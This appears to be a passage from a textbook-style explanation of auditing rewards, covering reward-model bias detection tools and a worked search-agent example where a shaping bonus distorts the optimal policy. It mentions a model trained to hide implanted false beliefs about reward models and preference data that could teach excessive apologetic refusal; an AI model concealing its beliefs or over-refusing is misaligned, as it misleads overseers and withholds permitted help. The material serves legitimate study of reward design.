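When the reward is a trained model, there are no hand-set weights to read and often no small case to solve. The designer can still look for what high-scoring outputs have in common, as OpenAI did with "goblin". Other researchers have tried to automate the search so that nobody has to suspect a particular word first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another, then filters them by testing whether the preference changes when the supposed cause does. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six possible biases in one reward model, including higher scores for redundant elaboration and polished language. Further training based on such findings made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

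A designer can also audit the human judgements behind a reward. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled texts for surface features that predict the label. In a collection of preferences about safety, the odds that people had preferred a response were up to 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. The designer may want such refusals for dangerous requests, but a model trained on this data could learn to apologise and refuse too often. In another part of the collection, none of the 95 candidate features reliably predicted which response people preferred. That part may have no superficial pattern, or it may have one that the features cannot describe.

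*Diff Mining* (2026) audits a trained model by looking for words that it favours more than a reference model does. The paper tested this method on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models like, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and had then trained to hide those beliefs. The comparison revealed several of the beliefs and their common theme, though which beliefs it revealed depended on the texts used. This kind of audit could have picked out "goblin" without anyone suspecting that word beforehand.

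Finding a feature does not show that it is a fault. Creature words might score well because playful writers use them and playfulness raises the reward. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself affects the score. Someone then has to judge whether the pattern is wanted. OpenAI, for example, found that most of its model's uses of "frog" were legitimate.

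### All the checks on one reward

Suppose a company builds an agent that searches for information before answering a customer. The agent can make up to five searches and cannot tell whether its answer is right, so its policy is the number of searches it makes.

| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% | 96% |

The reward has three terms and no discounting. The base reward is 1 for a correct answer. Each search incurs a penalty of 0.05, because a correct answer is worth a dollar to the company and a search costs it five cents. Each search also earns a bonus of 0.06, because untrained agents tend to answer without searching. The designer wrote that the penalty should reduce the number of searches, even at some loss of accuracy, and that the bonus should only speed up learning.

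The task is small enough to solve exactly.

| Terms in the reward | Best number of searches | Accuracy | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 96% | $0.71 |
| Correctness and price | 3 | 92% | $0.77 |
| Correctness and bonus | 5 | 96% | $0.71 |
| All three | 5 | 96% | $0.71 |

As intended, the price lowers accuracy by four percentage points and saves two searches, which are worth more to the company than the lost accuracy. The bonus accidentally cancels this change. It has no effect on the best policy when added to correctness alone, so a designer who tested it before introducing the price would have found nothing wrong.

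The same fault is visible in the trade-offs. Under the full reward, a correct answer scores 1.03 after three searches and 1.05 after five, but the company would never prefer to pay for two more searches to get the same answer.

If training finds the best policy each time, an ablation that removes only the price leaves the agent at five searches, so the price appears to do nothing. Removing only the bonus reduces the searches from five to three and lowers accuracy, so a designer who measured accuracy alone would keep the bonus. But the bonus reduces the value to the company, which is calculated without it. Trying several weights shows where this harm begins. The bonus changes nothing below 0.02, but the agent makes four searches between 0.02 and 0.04 and five above 0.04.

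To make the bonus potential-based, the designer sets the potential to 0.06 times the number of searches so far, and to zero once the agent answers. The agent still earns 0.06 for each search but loses the total when it answers, so the best number of searches returns to three. Making the price potential-based in the same way would cancel the saving the company wants.

Suppose the fixed policy in a STARC distance is to answer at once. The adjusted reward for a search is then what the agent gains by making one more search before it answers. With correctness and the price, the five gains are 0.25, 0.10, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.04. Adding the bonus changes them to 0.31, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. When each list is rescaled so that its squares add up to 1, the distance between them is 0.33, out of a maximum of 2. Adding the price to correctness alone moves the reward by 0.28. The accidental change from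 the bonus is therefore about as large as the intended change from the price, and the distance doesn't distinguish between them. For the potential-based bonus, the distance is zero.

Finally, the designer can audit the bonus by comparing runs that gave the same answer to the same question after different numbers of searches. The run with more searches always gets a larger bonus, even if the extra searches found nothing useful. A bonus for only the first search would still encourage an agent early in training to start searching, and the best policy would stop after three searches.
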